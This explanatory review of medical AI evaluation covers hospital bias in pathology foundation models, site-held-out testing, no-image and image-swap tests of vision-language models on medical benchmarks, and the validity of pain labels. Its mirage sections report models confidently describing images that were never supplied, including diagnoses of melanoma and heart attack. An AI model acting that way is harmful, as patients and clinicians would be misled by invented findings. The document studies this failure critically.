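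### How the models ranked in 2025

De Jong and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1 for robustness, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74, making Phikon-v2 less robust than its predecessor. A simple classifier identified the centre from Phikon-v2's representation with 99.3% accuracy, and the cancer type with 83%.

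The centre a patch came from also affected the errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. If the centre had no influence, 20% of these neighbours would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

PathoROB extended the comparison to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 centres. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and tended to be higher for models with more training data (a correlation of 0.69). BIFOLD, the Berlin institute whose researchers helped develop PathoROB, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

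A model can have a high index and still be poor at recognising disease, because its representation can have weak traces of both hospital and disease. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) included DINOv2-B, a network trained on everyday photographs, as a control. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images from breast-cancer patients at five Dutch centres, DINOv2-B had a higher index than 12 of 20 pathology models but was worse than all 20 at recognising tumours.

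Grisi and colleagues found a flaw in the index too. On Camelyon, PathoROB uses only the 11 nearest neighbours of each patch. Often each of these matches the patch on both disease and hospital or on neither, and then the patch doesn't count towards the score. The first neighbour to match on only one of the two typically appeared at about rank 149. Only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the model, so the index compares models on different patches.

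Their alternative measure finds each patch's five nearest *SO* and five nearest *OS* neighbours, however far away they are, and compares the average distances. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as the index (a rank correlation of 0.95), so the flaw doesn't overturn the earlier rankings. The measure also scores each patch separately, which reveals differences that a single average hides. Virchow2 and another model, CONCH, had the same median score, 0.20, but the hospital mattered at least as much as the disease for 13% of Virchow2's patches and 22.5% of CONCH's.

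Robustness rankings can change with the type of disturbance. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* simulated different staining conditions and tested classifiers for microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours. Classifiers built on UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 were more robust than those built on Virchow2.

### Can fine-tuning remove the hospital?

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, July 2026) reported a procedure that raised the PathoROB index of all ten models tested, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87, with "no observed trade-off" with performance. This table shows six of the ten models. Its two performance measures are the average score on 63 whole-slide tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, and the score of a linear probe that classifies patches.

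| Model | PathoROB index | Whole-slide tasks | Patch classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 55.6 → 57.3 | 86.3 → 85.5 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 54.6 → 58.0 | 84.4 → 84.6 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 55.4 → 56.8 | 84.8 → 85.1 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 → 0.868 | 56.7 → 56.9 | 83.5 → 82.4 |
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 53.3 → 55.0 | 80.2 → 79.8 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 54.1 → 55.8 | 79.3 → 80.7 |

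The whole-slide average rose for all ten models, but patch classification got worse for four of them, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. "No trade-off" is therefore true of the overall rankings but not of every task. The paper also reports a 43% improvement across benchmarks. That figure matches the average percentage drop in the models' combined leaderboard ranks, where lower is better. Ranks can change a lot when scores barely do, and the whole-slide average rose by only 1.7 points.

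The best evidence that the procedure works comes from Camelyon, because none of its five centres supplied data for the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's representations of the Camelyon patches clustered partly by medical centre and not at all by whether the patch contained cancer. Afterwards they clustered largely by cancer and hardly at all by centre. Phikon improved much less. Its index on Camelyon rose from 0.01 to 0.24, so the hospital still dominated its representations.

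Filiot and colleagues released two of the fine-tuned models, but as of September 2026 their paper did not explain the procedure. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, from November 2026, describes one that other researchers can repeat. It uses a public set of 91 slide images of 46 kinds of tissue, prepared with 13 versions of the H&E stain and scanned on seven scanners. The training works as follows:

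1. Pick two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. For each location, compare its representation under the first combination with all 900 under the second.
3. Adjust the model so that the matching location becomes more similar and the other 899 less so.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model has to use the tissue to find the match.

The index rose for all seven models tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. That gain somewhat overstates the improvement, because the study also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep. On a separate set of 38 slide-classification tasks, the AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04 for every model. But the probabilities became less accurate for four of the seven models, and on one set of TCGA patches, classification got worse in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points.

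The drop on TCGA could be a good sign or a bad one. The site indicates the cancer type in that dataset, so a model that stops using the site should score lower even if it recognises cancer just as well. The model could also have lost useful information about the tissue. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing the models on slides where every hospital contributes every type of cancer could.

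### Walking data from three Parkinson's studies

Movement measurements can also depend on the study that collected them. A public database of walking recordings combines three studies, labelled Ga, Ju and Si, in which people with and without Parkinson's disease wore eight force sensors under each foot. *A Compact Stance-Indexed Anterior–Posterior COP Representation for Parkinson's Disease Classification* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026) used one recording from each of 165 participants.

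Their method follows the centre of pressure, the point where the foot's load is concentrated, as it moves from heel to toe. At five moments in each step, they recorded its position averaged across both feet and the difference between left and right. They compared these ten features with a set of 35 that also included timing, loading and other measures. The final classifier could use at most six features from either set.

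In **leave-one-site-out** testing, a researcher removes one site's data before developing the model, tests the model on that site, and repeats this for every site. Sifat and colleagues did so with the three studies. They set their AUCs beside those that another researcher, Jin, had published for a model using the same database:

| Study held out | Ten features | 35 features | Jin's model |
|---|---|---|---|
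| Ga | 0.837 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Ju | 0.937 | 0.932 | 0.500 |
| Si | 0.946 | 0.867 | 0.833 |

Jin's model did no better than chance on Ju, although it was slightly ahead of the others on Ga. The Ju recordings can't be unusually hard to classify, since both of Sifat and colleagues' feature sets did well on them. When the researchers mixed the three studies and split the data by person, the 35 features had a higher AUC than the ten (0.908 compared with 0.894). When they held out whole studies, the ten features had the higher AUC (0.907 compared with 0.872). An ordinary subject-exclusive test would thus have favoured the feature set that transferred less well.

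It is unclear why Jin's model failed. Recognising the study would not have helped much with the diagnosis, because the share of participants with Parkinson's was similar in all three studies (54% to 62%). But the model also used age, weight, height and walking speed, and the studies recruited different people. The Parkinson's patients in Si had a median age of 63, younger than the healthy participants in Ju (65) and Ga (69). A rule about age learned from two studies might not work in the third. An AUC of exactly 0.500 could also have a technical cause, such as the model giving everyone the same score.

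Sifat and colleagues acknowledge that Jin used a different classifier and validated it on a single split, so the contrast is also not a controlled comparison of feature sets.

### When the best model on average is the worst for some patients

A model can also pass a test at a new hospital and still fail a group of patients there. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have fluid around the lungs. Model A is correct for 90% of the other 900 but only 40% of these 100, so its overall accuracy is 85%. Model B is correct for 80% of each group. A hospital comparing only overall accuracy would choose A, even though B is correct twice as often for patients with fluid around the lungs.

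*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's computer science department, describes OODSelect, a method that MIT researchers used to look for such groups in chest X-rays, cancer tissue images and other data. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting and ranked them by accuracy there. They then tested the models on data from a second setting and searched for cases that the top-ranked models tended to get wrong. The model that was best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. In chest X-rays, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity.

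These percentages need careful reading because OODSelect picks out cases that the best models fail on, which partly explains the high failure rate. Some cases are also hard for every model, and the researchers tried to separate these from failures caused by misleading cues. The finding about pleural conditions is more useful to a hospital, because doctors can identify patients with these conditions and check the model's accuracy on them before relying on it.

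### Leave-one-site-out testing and external validation

Holding out a site tests whether a model works on equipment and patients absent from its training data. But the sites in a shared database usually have more in common with each other than with an outside hospital. The same team may have chosen which cases to include and how to label them, and researchers who design features for the database may already know all its sites. For this reason, Sifat and colleagues state that their results are not external validation. In a true external validation, the developer fixes the model and its decision threshold, then tests them on data that others collected independently.

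Rahman and Bagci (2026), in *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, show how a test between two sites can be too easy. They used 5,300 dental X-rays from two clinics in Bangladesh to classify teeth as healthy, decayed, crowned or root-filled. When a network was trained on images from one clinic and tested on images from the other, its average F1 score was only 0.008 lower than in tests that mixed the clinics (0.979). But both clinics used the same X-ray unit and sensor, and the dataset's creators labelled all the images under one protocol. Rahman and Bagci therefore say that their test covers a change of patients but not of equipment.

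The average also hid a possible weakness in detecting decay, the finding a dentist would least want to miss. After training at the smaller clinic, the network found 88% of the decayed teeth at the larger one, compared with 94% in the mixed tests. The overall score fell by only 0.011 because the other three classes are easy to recognise. The 88% is imprecise because it comes from three training runs with widely different results.

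Even a test on independent data from one outside hospital is weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next, which may have a different scanner or mix of patients. Rahman and Bagci cite Youssef and colleagues, who argue that one successful external test doesn't establish that a model will work elsewhere, and that each hospital should repeat the validation on its own patients.

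## Can a model pass a medical image test without seeing the image?

The wording of a question about a medical image can reveal the answer, as can traces of a scanner or hospital in the image. A vision-language model takes an image and text and replies in text, and developers usually test it on multiple-choice questions that each come with an image. Suppose a question describes a heavy smoker who has lost weight and is coughing up blood, and asks what the chest X-ray shows. If the options are a lung tumour, a broken rib, a swallowed coin and a normal chest, most medical students would choose the tumour without looking at the X-ray.

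A simple check is to ask the same questions without the images. The model's accuracy is then its **no-image score**.

### Scores with the images removed

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran this check on four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using six benchmarks, three of them medical. They kept the usual prompts, which still told the models to answer from an image. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and was towards the top of that range for the medical ones.

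Some of this is luck. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions, and tossing a coin would get about half of them right. If a model scored 80% with the images, a coin would "retain" 63% of its accuracy. A fairer ratio subtracts the score expected from guessing:

raw ratio = no-image score / score with images

corrected ratio = (no-image score − chance) / (score with images − chance)

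A corrected ratio of 0 means that, without the images, the model did no better than guessing, and a ratio of 1 means that it scored as well without the images as with them.

The other two medical benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions), have five options, so chance is 20%. For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues give the number of questions answered correctly without images, from which we can work out both ratios:

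| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
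| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. By these counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on both benchmarks. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and 36.7 points higher with them. The counts come from a later part of the study, so the mismatch may be due to a separate run.

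Gemini 3 Pro also did better than its predecessor with images and worse without them. Because the counts don't separate wrong answers from refusals, this could mean either that it relied more on the images or that it declined to answer more often when they were missing.

### Microsoft's six stress tests

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Microsoft, made a wider range of changes to the questions. It tested up to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the older GPT-4o, mostly on questions from two sets named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. The table shows the changes and how GPT-5's accuracy responded to each.

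| Test | Questions | Change | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 743 from NEJM | Image removed | 80.9% → 67.6% |
| 1 | 1,141 from JAMA | Image removed | 86.6% → 82.9% |
| 2 | 175 from NEJM that need the image | Image removed | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| 3 | The same 175 | Options reordered | Without images: 37.7% → 32.0%. With images: 66.3% → 70.9% |
| 4 | The same 175 | All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | Without images: 37.7% → 20.0%. With images: 66.3% → 90.9% |
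| 5 | 40 from NEJM | Image swapped for one that matches a wrong option | 83.3% → 51.7% |
| 6 | About 100 from NEJM and VQA-RAD | Model told to reason step by step | Lower (as for every model except o4-mini) |

The JAMA result is not evidence of a fault in GPT-5, because a patient's history is legitimate clinical evidence that a good doctor would also use. Gu and colleagues had three clinicians rate each benchmark, and by those ratings, people can mostly solve JAMA from the text. GPT-5's 87% on JAMA is therefore not a measure of how well it reads images.

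The second test addresses this objection. Clinicians agreed that its 175 questions required the image, and the researchers chose questions whose text gave no clue. Often the text was only "What is the diagnosis?" followed by five options. GPT-5 still got 37.71% right without images, compared with 66.28% with them. The raw ratio is 37.71 / 66.28, or 0.57. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores gives a corrected ratio of (37.71 − 20) / (66.28 − 20), or 0.38.

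The 0.57 includes answers that GPT-5 would have got right by guessing at random. The 0.38 means that GPT-5 got about two-fifths of the way from chance to its full score using the words alone. The 95% Wilson interval for its no-image score runs from 31% to 45%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the score, and some clue must have survived the clinicians' selection. Neither ratio measures the share of its correct answers that GPT-5 reached without using the image when it had one.

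The correction doesn't work when a model declines to answer. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images, far below chance, because it often replied that it couldn't see an image. Its corrected ratio would be −0.63, which has no useful meaning. Declining is the right response to a missing image, so researchers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Where the clues come from

When the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", any clue must lie in the options. In the fourth test, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options one at a time with answers taken from unrelated questions. GPT-5's no-image score fell from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and finally 20.0%, exactly chance. The right answer was there throughout, so GPT-5 must have been using the combination of options rather than recognizing the right answer in isolation.

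A model can answer correctly without the image in at least two ways. The questions are public, so it may have seen the question and answer in training and recognized them from the five diagnoses listed. Or it may have picked the most common of the five diagnoses, which happened to be right. The test can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because replacing the wrong options disrupts both.

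A variant of this test replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". GPT-5's no-image score rose by five points, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the models treated "Unknown" as a weak wrong answer instead of a chance to abstain. The size of the gain fits this explanation, since ruling out one of five options raises the expected score from random guessing from 20% to 25%. But they also describe the gain as consistent across all models, although o3's score fell by three points.

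The evidence from reordering the options is weaker. Without images, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 questions correctly after the reordering, which Gu and colleagues attribute to a reliance on where the answer usually appears. With images, it answered eight more correctly, which they say may be random variation. If so, random variation could also explain much of the drop of 10. The score of o4-mini without images did not change.

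Asadi and colleagues went further and trained a model to exploit whatever clues a benchmark contains. They used *ReXVQA*, by Pal, Lee and colleagues, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. They trained a text-only language model on 100,000 of the questions and answers, without the X-rays. The model has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small compared with the leading models.

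Although this model had never received an X-ray, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models in the comparison on questions held back from training, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

The result means that outscoring the radiologists on this benchmark is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray. It doesn't mean that X-rays are useless, because the model, unlike the radiologists, had studied 100,000 questions from the same source. Nor does it mean that the other models relied on the same clues. Asadi and colleagues did not identify the clues, but they suggest that when language models help to write a benchmark, they may leave patterns that people can't spot.

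### Telling the model that the image is missing

A no-image score also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues repeated part of their test with GPT-5.1, but told it that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

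They infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question's wording when told to guess, but otherwise answers as though it had an image, using patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. That is possible, but the new instruction also asked the model to explain its answer in writing, so the prompts differed in more than one way.

Whatever the cause, the drop matters to people who build benchmarks. They commonly look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess the answers, and this method will miss some of those questions. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) therefore withheld images from exam questions without telling the models.

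Naming the dataset in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's no-image scores on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The model had probably learned something about these sets of questions during training.

### Does the model ignore the image when it has one?

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it is there, just as a radiologist might guess the smoker's tumour from the history and still read the X-ray carefully. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) makes this point about its own results, where one specialised model averaged 48.0% on questions about tissue slides without seeing any slides. As *Mirage Probes* (2026) explains, we can't tell from an answer alone whether the model relied on the image. We have to compare it with the answer the model gives under other conditions.

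In the fourth Microsoft test, when all the wrong options were irrelevant, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the images and 90.9% with them. The text was the same both times, so the whole difference came from the images. But the task was easy. If the wrong options concern different parts of the body, recognising the organ may be enough to answer correctly.

A more direct method is to keep the question and change the image. In their fifth test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one showing a disease listed as a wrong option, which then became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

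The answer that matched the new image counted as correct, so the fall in scores means that the models identified the disease in the new image less often than the disease in the original. Gu and colleagues call this fall a collapse and attribute it to shortcuts. If the original answer had still counted as correct, a fall would have shown that the models were using the images.

The remaining 51.7% is too high for a model that ignored the images. If GPT-5 had repeated its original answers, the 83.3% that were right would all now be wrong, and it could have scored at most 16.7%. It must therefore have changed its answer to match the new image in at least 35% of the trials. The percentages fit 120 trials, three for each question, so this is unlikely to be due to chance.

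The wrong answers may have several causes. In one example, the original image showed dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin. GPT-5 correctly changed its answer for replacement images of endocarditis and lichen planus, but still answered dermatomyositis for one of porphyria, which could be a shortcut. In another example, the original answer was a Chiari malformation, and all five models answered "Paget disease" when the replacement image showed a cerebral aneurysm. They evidently responded to the new image but misread it. The researchers found the replacements through an image search and acknowledge that some may have been harder to interpret.

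GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 41.7% in this test. Gu and colleagues calculate a robustness score that penalises only falls in accuracy, so GPT-4o gets full marks for this test despite having the lowest accuracy on the original images.

### Swapping chest X-rays between patients

A model may change its answer when given any new image, even one that shows the same disease. To account for this, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used two swaps in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finding was present, and then replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. In one swap, the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other, it was reversed. A model that reads X-rays should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

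The table shows results for five vision-language models. The last two columns cover only questions the model answered correctly with the original X-ray.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Answers changed, same finding | Answers changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
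| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

The first three models clearly used the X-rays. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed, so they were affected by something in the images other than the finding.

Even the first three models kept roughly half of their answers after a swap made the opposite answer correct. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a simple classifier that uses only the image, and it kept 40% of its answers after the same swap. Much of the models' failure may therefore come from misreading X-rays rather than from relying on the question.

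This audit shows that a no-image test can reveal little about a single model. Without an X-ray, Qwen3-VL reproduced 64% of its correct answers, but swapping the X-rays showed that it does use them. Gemma declined every question about a finding when it had no X-ray, which is ideal, but it repeated its original answer 46% of the time when given an X-ray with the opposite finding.

The mix of questions also affected the scores. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that never received an image, scored 55.3% on the 2,548 questions, above both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma by 4.5 points. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. For questions like these, 50% is the wrong value for chance in the corrected ratio, and researchers should compare the model with the best constant answer instead.

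On the questions that needed the X-ray, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 53.0% for the text-only model, which suggests that Gemma used the image. But in a separate set of 200 cases with equal numbers of each answer, the AI systems did much worse than specialists, scoring between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 86% and 82%.

### Describing an image that does not exist

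Models that answer without an image often describe one. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to something real. In a mirage, the model bases its whole answer on an input it never received.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, each about an image they did not supply. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added a common instruction to base answers on the visual evidence.

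The details were specific and inconsistent. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described a kidney's filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described branching heart muscle fibres. The models reported the missing image more often in their chat applications than when a program called them directly. Adding a line of text stating that there was one attachment brought the mirages back.

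Many of the invented findings were serious diseases. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: skin moles, heart tracings, brain MRI, chest X-rays and tissue slides. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

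This test covers one model, and the prompt pushed it towards a diagnosis by asking for one and falsely stating that an image was attached. The false statement is realistic, because software may report an attachment after an upload has failed. The model could then give a patient a confident diagnosis of melanoma without having received the photograph.

As part of Microsoft's sixth test, Gu and colleagues audited the models' written reasoning and found that, even with the image available, some correct answers also came with descriptions of features that weren't in it. In other cases, the model misread the image at the start and its later steps reinforced the error. Sometimes it described one region after another, but the descriptions didn't lead to the answer. They present these as examples and don't report how common each one was.

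More reasoning did not reliably help either. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points. Raising o3's reasoning effort on another benchmark made little difference.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing an existing benchmark:

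1. Have every model in the comparison answer all the questions without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and remove whatever it can answer too.
4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

They applied it to three benchmarks and three models, without the optional step, and it removed about three-quarters of the questions in each benchmark. On MicroVQA, 240 of 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. On MedXpertQA-MM, 514 of 2,000 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1%.

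If three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions. B-Clean would remove all of these, including good ones, so it would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of the questions didn't need an image.

The overlap between the models' correct answers suggests that this happened often on MicroVQA. Without images, the three models got 44%, 45% and 32% of the questions right. If their correct answers had been unrelated, about 219 questions would have remained, close to the actual 240. If most of the removed questions had contained a clue that all three models could use, the models would have answered the same questions correctly, and many more questions would have remained.

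The lower scores are also partly due to how the questions were selected. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. B-Clean keeps only the questions that a model got wrong from the text alone, which puts a model that combines its text-only answer with the image at a disadvantage. The cleaned score can therefore understate how well the model interprets images.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaned scores are only relative and apply only to the models used in the cleaning. The rankings also changed only modestly. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on two of them. The larger change was on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 went from eight points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to one point behind.

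For most purposes, it is simpler to keep all the questions and report the scores with and without images side by side. The test then loses no good questions and stays the same when a new model joins the comparison. Asadi and colleagues also recommend measuring the difference between the two scores.

### Newer models and training them to decline

Newer models have replaced all those the Stanford and Microsoft teams tested, so the teams' percentages should not be used to judge a model released in late 2026. Among the tested models, Gu and colleagues found that successive generations improved even under their stress tests, but Asadi and colleagues found that some newer versions produced more mirages than the ones they replaced.

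Studies from later in 2026 indicate that the behaviour persisted, at least in the models they covered. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 examples from 10 subject areas and found mirage rates of 57% to 75%. They then used a separate network to check how well the image matched the question before releasing an answer. The best version cut the rate to about 6%. Such a filter can catch a blank or unrelated image, but it can't show whether the model used a matching image.

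Training can also teach a model to decline when it lacks the right image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) applied one procedure to 10 models and reduced their mirage rates from 45–88% to 3–18%, though the models also sometimes declined when the image was valid. After training, they no longer described blank images. The remaining mirages came from images of the right kind that belonged to a different question. A model would receive the same kind of mismatched image if a hospital attached the wrong patient's chest X-ray.

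## Do the labels and the learned representation keep the distinctions clinicians need?

A model can mislead a clinician even with the right image from the right patient, if its developers trained it to predict something other than what the clinician wants to know. This happens easily with pain, because nobody can measure it directly. Researchers label pain data by what patients report, how their faces move or how strong a stimulus they received. A model can predict one of these well and the others badly.

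### Scoring pain from the face

Clinicians usually treat the patient's own report as the standard, as the review *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* notes. People with severe dementia often can't give one, which is why Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPain*, and others want software that scores the face instead. The most widely used score is the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity index (PSPI), which combines six facial movements called action units (AU):

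PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 raised cheeks, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose and AU10 a raised upper lip. Each gets a value from 0 to 5. AU43 is 1 if the eyes are closed and 0 if they are open, so the index runs from 0 to 16. A face with AU4 at 3, AU6 at 2, AU7 at 4, AU10 at 1 and open eyes scores 3 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 8.

The formula doesn't measure what the person feels. Someone who frowns and narrows their eyes in concentration might score 6 without any pain, while someone in severe pain who keeps a still face scores 0. A model that predicted both PSPI scores perfectly would rank the two people's pain in the wrong order.

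In *Pain in 3D*, Lin, Mehraban and colleagues (2025) generated 82,500 artificial face images with known PSPI values. Training their model on these images before training it on real patients raised the correlation between its output and the patients' PSPI from 0.36 to 0.53. The artificial images don't record anyone's pain, so the gain means that the model got better at reading facial movements, which improves pain measurement only to the extent that PSPI tracks pain.

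Checking artificial faces with the same index can also be circular. Some of the prompts that Taati and colleagues used to generate "pain" faces asked for lowered brows and raised cheeks, both part of PSPI. The resulting faces scored higher than neutral ones on measures based on the same movements, but this partly confirms that the image generator produced what the prompts described.

### Does PSPI track what patients report?

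*Pain in 3D* describes PSPI as strongly correlated with self-reported pain across diverse populations. *ReMiX-MAE* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the correlation in the original 2008 study as 0.36 to 0.37 and calls it moderate. "Moderate" is the better description, since a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in patients' ratings (0.37² = 0.14).

In Bi and colleagues' own data, from 72 videos of 36 patients at a pain clinic, the correlation between a video's average PSPI and the patient's rating was about −0.07. For the share of frames with a high PSPI, the correlation was 0.03. The small sample probably doesn't explain the difference from the 2008 result. Many patients appear in more than one video, but even with a sample size of 36, the 95% interval around −0.07 runs from −0.39 to 0.26.

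The two studies differed in several other ways. Prkachin and Solomon's *The structure, reliability and validity of pain expression* describes the first study, and *Head movements and postures as pain behavior* gives further details.

| | 2008 shoulder study | 2026 clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 129 with shoulder pain | 36 with chronic pain |
| Situation | Moving the painful shoulder, then the other one | Routine visit, before or after an injection |
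| Rating | Maximum pain during each movement | Current pain just after a one-minute video |
| Eye closure | Part of the facial coding | Software's blink signal used as a substitute |

Talking was a common cause of mismatches in the clinic, because it moves the brow and eyelids. Averaging scores over a minute makes the problem worse. A patient who has a PSPI of 8 during a two-second wince and 0 otherwise averages 0.27, while one who talks throughout with a constant score of 2 averages 2. Bi and colleagues found that high scores came in brief, scattered peaks. A score based on peaks might have done better, but they reported no correlation for the maximum they calculated for each video.

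The shoulder tests also provoked pain deliberately, and patients gave an average rating of 4.8 for the affected side and 1.4 for the other. The face can then react to a sudden change in pain, which a patient with constant pain may not have. Faces also tend to react little to mild pain. Hayashi, Ikemoto and colleagues (2018) studied this mismatch between expression and rating in 12 healthy volunteers in *Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating*. But mild pain can't be the main reason in the clinic, because at least 28 of the 72 videos came with a rating of 6 or more out of 10.

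PSPI may still be useful in some settings despite the result of −0.07. The review *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* found that PSPI and several individual facial movements were associated with pain in people with dementia, the group for whom facial scoring matters most. But some of that evidence compares faces with observers' pain scales, which also score the face. A developer who wants to use PSPI as a label needs evidence from the patients and situations that clinicians will use the tool for.

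A better label doesn't make the task easier. Bi and colleagues trained their models on patients' ratings, grouped into five levels. On new patients, their best models chose the right level for 30% of videos, while always choosing the most common level would have been right for 25%. They also excluded the eight videos in which PSPI and the rating disagreed most, despite concluding that PSPI is not a reliable substitute for the rating. This probably removed some of the cases that are hardest to judge from video.

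*EEG-Based Acute Pain Classification* (2025) labelled each EEG segment with the strength of the laser pulse the person had just received, instead of using pain ratings. It argues that attention and anxiety affect ratings, so the same person may rate two identical pulses very differently. Pulse strength is precise, but it doesn't measure how much pain the person felt. If a painkiller halved the pain from a pulse, the label would stay the same, and a model with perfect accuracy would miss the relief. The paper accepts that its labels lose the gradations clinicians see at the bedside and offers them as a clean target for early development.

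### Which patients end up next to each other?

A model trained on a sound label only has to keep the distinction that the label names. If hospital readmission depends on haemoglobin but not on red cell size, a model that predicts readmission could merge the two kinds of anaemia mentioned near the start without losing accuracy. For example, it could give two patients with the same low haemoglobin, 9 grams per decilitre, the same representation even if one patient's red cells had an average volume of 70 femtolitres and the other's a normal 90.

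The correspondence score, which Lotfian Delouee and colleagues proposed in August 2026, is meant to catch such losses before anyone reuses a representation. It compares the distances between patients in the original blood results with the distances between the same patients in the representation, and it needs no diagnoses. When the representation has fewer numbers than the original record, the score combines four measures:

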